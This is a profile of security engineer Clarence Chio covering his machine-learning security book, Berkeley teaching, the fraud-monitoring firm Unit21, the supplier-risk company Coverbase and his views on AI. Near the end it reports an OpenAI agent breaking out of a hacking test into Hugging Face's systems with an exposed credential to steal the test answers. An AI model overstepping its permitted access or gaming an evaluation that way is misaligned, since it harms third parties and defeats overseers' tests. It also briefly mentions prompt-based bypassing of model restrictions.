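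Chio and Freeman also wrote in the book's final chapter that attacks on machine learning had "rarely been observed in the wild". This was debatable even then, because their opening chapter describes spammers who test different versions of an email to learn what gets past a filter. They probably had in mind the more mathematical attacks from Chio's DEF CON talk. Assuming that attacks are rare would be a mistake today, when anyone can try to bypass a language model's restrictions with a prompt.

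The worked example on network attacks uses NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of data from a network simulated in 1998. In 2010, Sommer and Paxson already considered data that old unsuitable. Some of the printed code also needs changes because it calls a function that exists only in Python 2, which lost official support in 2020.

### Teaching at Berkeley

The Org lists Chio as an adjunct professor at Berkeley. A speaker bio from ELC, a group for engineering leaders, calls Chio an adjunct lecturer and mentions a graduate course on machine learning and security. QCon San Francisco's bio mentions two classes on applied machine learning, and a more recent SecurityInfoWatch bio mentions courses on AI and security. None of these sources gives a course number.

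Chio very likely teaches or has taught CYBER 207, Applied Machine Learning for Cybersecurity, an advanced course in Berkeley's online master's programme in cybersecurity. The Org lists him in that programme and the subject matches his work, but Berkeley's catalogues don't confirm it. UC Berkeley's *Information and Cybersecurity* catalogue shows that the course was offered in autumn 2022 and in spring and summer 2023, but lists no instructor. An earlier catalogue, with terms up to spring 2020, lists someone called Gillick. The course is described as 14 weeks of classes that emphasise intuition and practical examples over theory.

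The Org is also the only source for the claim that Chio received a Distinguished Faculty Award from the programme in 2023. This may well be true, but it is unverified without confirmation from Berkeley.

Chio offered a two-day course for software engineers through QCon. Students spend two hours building a spam filter, then use what they know about how it works to write an email by hand that gets past it. They also learn to use LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input most influenced a model's decision. On the second day, they build a network intrusion detector with two different models and compare the results.

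## What did Chio build at Unit21 and Coverbase?

Unit21 and Coverbase both sell software to people who have to spot problems for a company but don't write code. Unit21's software is for financial crime teams, and Coverbase's is for teams that check suppliers.

### The problem Unit21 took on

Banks, payment companies and crypto exchanges lose money to fraud, and the law requires them to look for money laundering and report it. In the United States, they send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that receives more than four million a year.

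The people who do this work are often former investigators rather than programmers. Chio said on Floating Questions that any defence they put in place was useless within a week or two because criminals changed their methods. To update a rule, the staff had to ask a busy engineering team or the company that sold them the software.

Chio had seen this from the engineer's side at Shape, where security staff described an attack and he wrote the rule to block it. One night he deployed a rule, closed his computer and got a frantic call four hours later. The client's website had been down the whole time, losing $2 million an hour in bookings. The story comes from Not Boring's *Unit21*, a 2021 essay that Unit21 paid for, so it is best treated as the founders' own version. It is an odd argument for taking engineers out of the process, since a compliance analyst could make the same mistake, and it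 supports testing rules before they go live at least as well.

### One rule, from deposit to report

A hypothetical rule might flag any customer who makes three cash deposits of $8,000 to $9,999 within seven days. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some criminals split larger sums into deposits below that limit. Investigators call this structuring, and it is itself a crime.

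The bank first sends Unit21 its data, which can include logins and account changes as well as payments. Older products looked at a few standard facts, such as the amount and the destination country, but Unit21's founders told eBay they would treat any data like a transaction. For example, an eBay analyst could label sales of Pokémon cards, and the system would learn that a Charizard usually sells for $100 and flag one that sold for $1,000. By 2021, according to Not Boring, between 50% and 95% of customers' data had no fixed format, and Unit21 was testing a machine-learning model to convert it to a common one.

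Next, an analyst uses drop-down menus to build the rule: at least three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $9,999 by the same customer within seven days. The software turns these choices into code. Chio says the first version was about this simple, and customers liked it mainly because they no longer had to wait for engineers.

Suppose a customer then deposits $9,200 on Monday, $8,700 on Wednesday and $9,500 on Friday. Each deposit is under $10,000, but together they total $27,400, and the third triggers an alert. An analyst opens a case, looks at the customer's history and identity checks, and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. The system keeps a permanent record of each step for auditors. If the analyst still finds the deposits suspicious, the bank files a report with FinCEN.

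The rule would also catch a restaurant that takes its cash to the bank every other day. If the bank has 40 such businesses and two customers who are structuring, the rule produces 42 alerts a week, and fewer than 5% of them are real. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that Unit21 lets its customers apply different thresholds to different groups, so the analyst could set different limits for restaurants. That removes most of the false alarms, but it also helps a launderer who owns a restaurant. Anyone who works out the limits can also avoid an alert by depositing $7,900.

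Trisha Kothari, Unit21's other founder, had dealt with this trade-off at Affirm, which lends to shoppers at the checkout. Affirm judged its fraud team on false positives as well as fraud, because a company can eliminate fraud by rejecting every transaction. Kothari told Asplund in *Trisha Kothari, CEO of Unit21, on the fraud problem in fintech* that Affirm also found far more fraud among buyers of hair extensions than among buyers of mattresses.

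Chio thinks the ability to change defences quickly is most of what it takes to stop attackers. He argues that they go after the easiest target, so a modest obstacle is often enough to send them elsewhere. This makes sense for fraud, where the bank stops losing money once the thief gives up. It is less convincing for money laundering, because the bank has a duty to notice and report launderers, and one who moves to another bank is still laundering money.

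### Founding, funding and Chio's job

Chio left Shape in 2017 and Kothari left Affirm in 2018. They met at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people working out what to do next, and wrote to 300 people on LinkedIn with "Anti-Money Laundering" in their job titles. One recipient, who ran anti-money laundering at eBay, was inviting bids in three weeks and suggested that their company submit one. Chio and Kothari had no company, so they incorporated one, built a prototype and took along a former colleague of Kothari's to make the team look bigger. eBay told them they were the front-runners among four finalists, but eventually decided they were too small.

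In December 2018 they raised a small seed round from Gradient Ventures, Google's AI investment fund. Coinbase, the crypto exchange, became their first customer in July 2019. The "Unit" in the company's name comes from Coinbase's investigators, many of them former police or intelligence officers, who called themselves "the unit". Chio says that 21 is the section of California's penal code on attempted financial crimes, though Section 21a defines an attempt at any crime.

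Unit21 announced a $13 million investment in October 2020, led by A.Capital Ventures, with a founder of Shape among the investors. In July 2021 it raised $34 million at a valuation of $300 million, led by Tiger Global, and reported that revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Its clients included Intuit and the online bank Chime (Unit21, 2021). By March 2026 the company put its total funding at $92 million. The roughly $45 million not covered by the two announced rounds is far too much for a small seed round, so there was almost certainly a third large round after July 2021.

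As chief technology officer, Chio had to stop doing much of the engineering himself. The notes to his August 2022 interview on The Tech Trek mention "giving up the building hat" and learning to let go earlier than feels necessary. They define a founder's job as finding, developing and supporting experts. On Floating Questions, Chio said his first instinct on seeing a colleague do something differently was to take over. He came to see this as unworkable in a growing company and often wrong, because a different method can be just as good.

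It is hard to tell how much of Unit21's product Chio wrote. The company now credits its first employee, Tyler Allen, with writing the first lines of code in 2019. But Chio and Kothari had shown eBay a prototype the year before, so Unit21 presumably means the code behind the finished product.

### From explainable rules to AI agents

In 2020 Kothari told VentureBeat that "black box machine learning won't work in the compliance space", because a financial firm has to show regulators that its system is not biased. She wanted compliance staff to control every threshold. Chio had earlier made a similar case for explainable rules, but he had stressed how easily people could understand a decision rather than what a regulator would accept.

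Kothari objected to opacity, not to machine learning, which Unit21 already used. She later told Asplund that the company scored new alerts by learning from each customer's past decisions, and showed why one alert scored higher than another. A visible threshold makes bias easier to find but doesn't prevent it. The deposit rule above, for example, is clear but would affect people who run cash businesses most.

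In March 2026, after Chio had left, Unit21 relaunched with a platform rebuilt around AI agents, which collect a customer's transactions, check sanctions lists and news coverage, and draft the report to FinCEN. Other agents analyze how analysts resolved past alerts and recommend new rules. This is close to the mix of machine learning and fixed rules that Chio proposed in 2015. In April 2026, Allen replaced Kothari as chief executive, and Kothari stayed on as chairman.

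The performance figures all come from Unit21 and aren't very consistent. In March, it advertised "up to" 93% fewer false positives and 80% faster investigations. A month later, it gave the 93% figure without "up to" and reported that alert reviews were 44% faster. The two companies it named in March had smaller gains: Nexo cut false positives by 57%, and Underdog cut all its alerts by 72%. Neither announcement gave a figure for missed crimes, so it isn't clear whether reducing false alarms meant missing more of them.

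### Coverbase

A company that buys payroll software gives the supplier its employees' bank details, so a breach at the supplier can expose them. Before signing, a careful buyer sends the supplier a questionnaire about topics such as encryption and staff access. Chio has talked about reviews with 400 questions. The buyer also asks for documents, often including a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the supplier's security controls. Someone then compares the answers with the documents and decides which gaps matter. Many companies repeat this review every year.

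Chio founded Coverbase with Kao Zi Chong to automate much of this. Its AI agents screen suppliers, extract information from their documents and check whether the evidence supports suppliers' claims about their controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coverbase raises $16.5M to expand its AI procurement and risk platform* (2025). For instance, if a supplier says it encrypts all its backups but its SOC 2 report notes an exception for one old system, the software should show a reviewer both statements. Coverbase also handles contracts, purchase orders and monitoring after the purchase.

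Canapi Ventures led the $16.5 million round, which the company announced on 20 November 2025. With an earlier $3.5 million, this brought total funding to $20 million, the same figure as in Chio's author biography in June 2026. Coverbase then had more than 40 customers, including the insurer Nationwide, the identity software company Okta, and Coinbase, which had also been Unit21's first customer.

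Coverbase claims that its customers cut their procurement workload by 90% to 92%. FinTech Global's *Coverbase unveils AI procurement platform after $20m raise* (2025) reported that the company valued the time saved at $180 million across more than 40 clients. That is an average of up to $4.5 million per client, or 45,000 hours at $100 an hour, which is about 22 people working full time for a year. A large bank might save that much, but supplier risk teams are usually small, so the total probably includes other departments, several years or projected savings.

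Coverbase hasn't explained which tasks it counted, over what period, or who measured them. The percentage also doesn't show whether the reviews improved, since a team could finish in a tenth of the time and still miss a supplier that later leaks the company's data. A more useful test would give the software and experienced reviewers the same old supplier files, some from companies that later had a breach, and compare what each found.

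### What Chio has said about AI since 2023

Chio now talks about AI mainly as the head of Coverbase, which sells it. Much of his public advice is that businesses should replace questionnaires with continuous, automated checks, and Coverbase benefits when they do.

He mainly argues that AI has made questionnaires almost meaningless. He explained in Compliance Podcast Network's *Clarence Chio on Rethinking Third-Party Due Diligence in the Age of AI* that suppliers can have one model write flawless answers and buyers can have another read them. He thinks supplier checks should be as sceptical as banks, and in July 2026 he told Third Party Threat Hunters that no bank asks people withdrawing money whether their purpose is legitimate and then takes their word for it.

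He made a similar case about certificates in a June 2026 opinion piece for MedCity News, *Healthcare’s Assurance Infrastructure Is Broken. The Compliance Industry Built It That Way*. His example was Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. Former customers had accused it of faking audit reports after finding 494 SOC 2 reports, all but one nearly identical. Chio first described this as an accusation but later in the piece called the reports "an outright fabrication", which goes further than the evidence he gave.

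Coverbase's proposed alternative is Trust MCP, free software that gives a buyer's AI agents direct access to verified evidence about a supplier. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data. Fresh technical evidence would be harder to fake than questionnaire answers. But the supplier still decides what to share, and Chio says the hard part of supplier security is relying on companies you don't control.

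In an article for Information Security Buzz on 18 March 2026, he also warned that AI suppliers take in sensitive data, pass it to other companies and change so quickly that a buyer can't easily trace where the data goes. AI can help by detecting when a supplier's software starts behaving differently. He concedes that an alert is of limited use if the buyer depends too heavily on the supplier to stop using it, so he wants purchasing departments to negotiate security terms and exit rights at the start. The 19 March episode of Risk Management Show covered an incident at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI, as an example of supplier risk.

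Outside evidence supports part of this. In March 2026, attackers released a corrupted version of the free AI tool LiteLLM that was available for only 40 minutes. Hinton (2026) reports in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* that the AI data company Mercor installed it and later reported a breach. An annual review would almost certainly have missed this, though a continuous check might also have been too slow. Hinton also reports that Black Kite, which sells supplier risk data, scanned 18,160 AI suppliers from outside and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at about a third. Black Kite's research chief called each flag a potential exposure rather than a confirmed vulnerability, so constant scanning brings back the problem of false positives.

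Chio thinks AI amplifies the processes a company already has, so automation can make weak oversight worse, according to the host's summary of his TechSpective interview on 10 March 2026. Two weeks later he told Day (2026), in *The Pace of TPRM*, that companies should use AI to rethink supplier checks instead of doing the same tasks faster. He also wants AI systems to pass uncertain cases to people rather than guess, according to Compliance Podcast Network.

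He is less consistent about jobs. In July 2026 he told risk professionals that AI would take over their paperwork, and that those who learned to use it would have the most secure positions. On Floating Questions he had described an early customer where three jobs in risk had become one, and called this great for productivity. Both may be right, but combining jobs could leave some of the people who held them out of work.

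Chio takes no position on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate AI in these interviews, articles and episode summaries. He comes closest on Floating Questions, where he recalled that when OpenAI began warning about dangerous AI, around the time of his DEF CON talk, "everyone was thinking, that's crazy", because hardly anyone was using AI yet. He added that the subject had since become very big.

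In July 2026 Chio discussed the OpenAI agent that had broken out of a test of its hacking skills and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. He said such incidents were "bound to happen" with large numbers of tireless agents, and he didn't doubt that this one was real. But he accused OpenAI of "a bit of fear-mongering" and called the story great marketing. He thought the break-in was elementary, because the agent had found a login credential that somebody had left exposed.

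Chio sounded more worried about who owns the technology. He told Rui that a handful of places hold most of the equity in cutting-edge companies, and that AI firms would get their power from controlling data, because the models were becoming interchangeable. He didn't see how this could lead to a fairer distribution of wealth, and said he had no solution.
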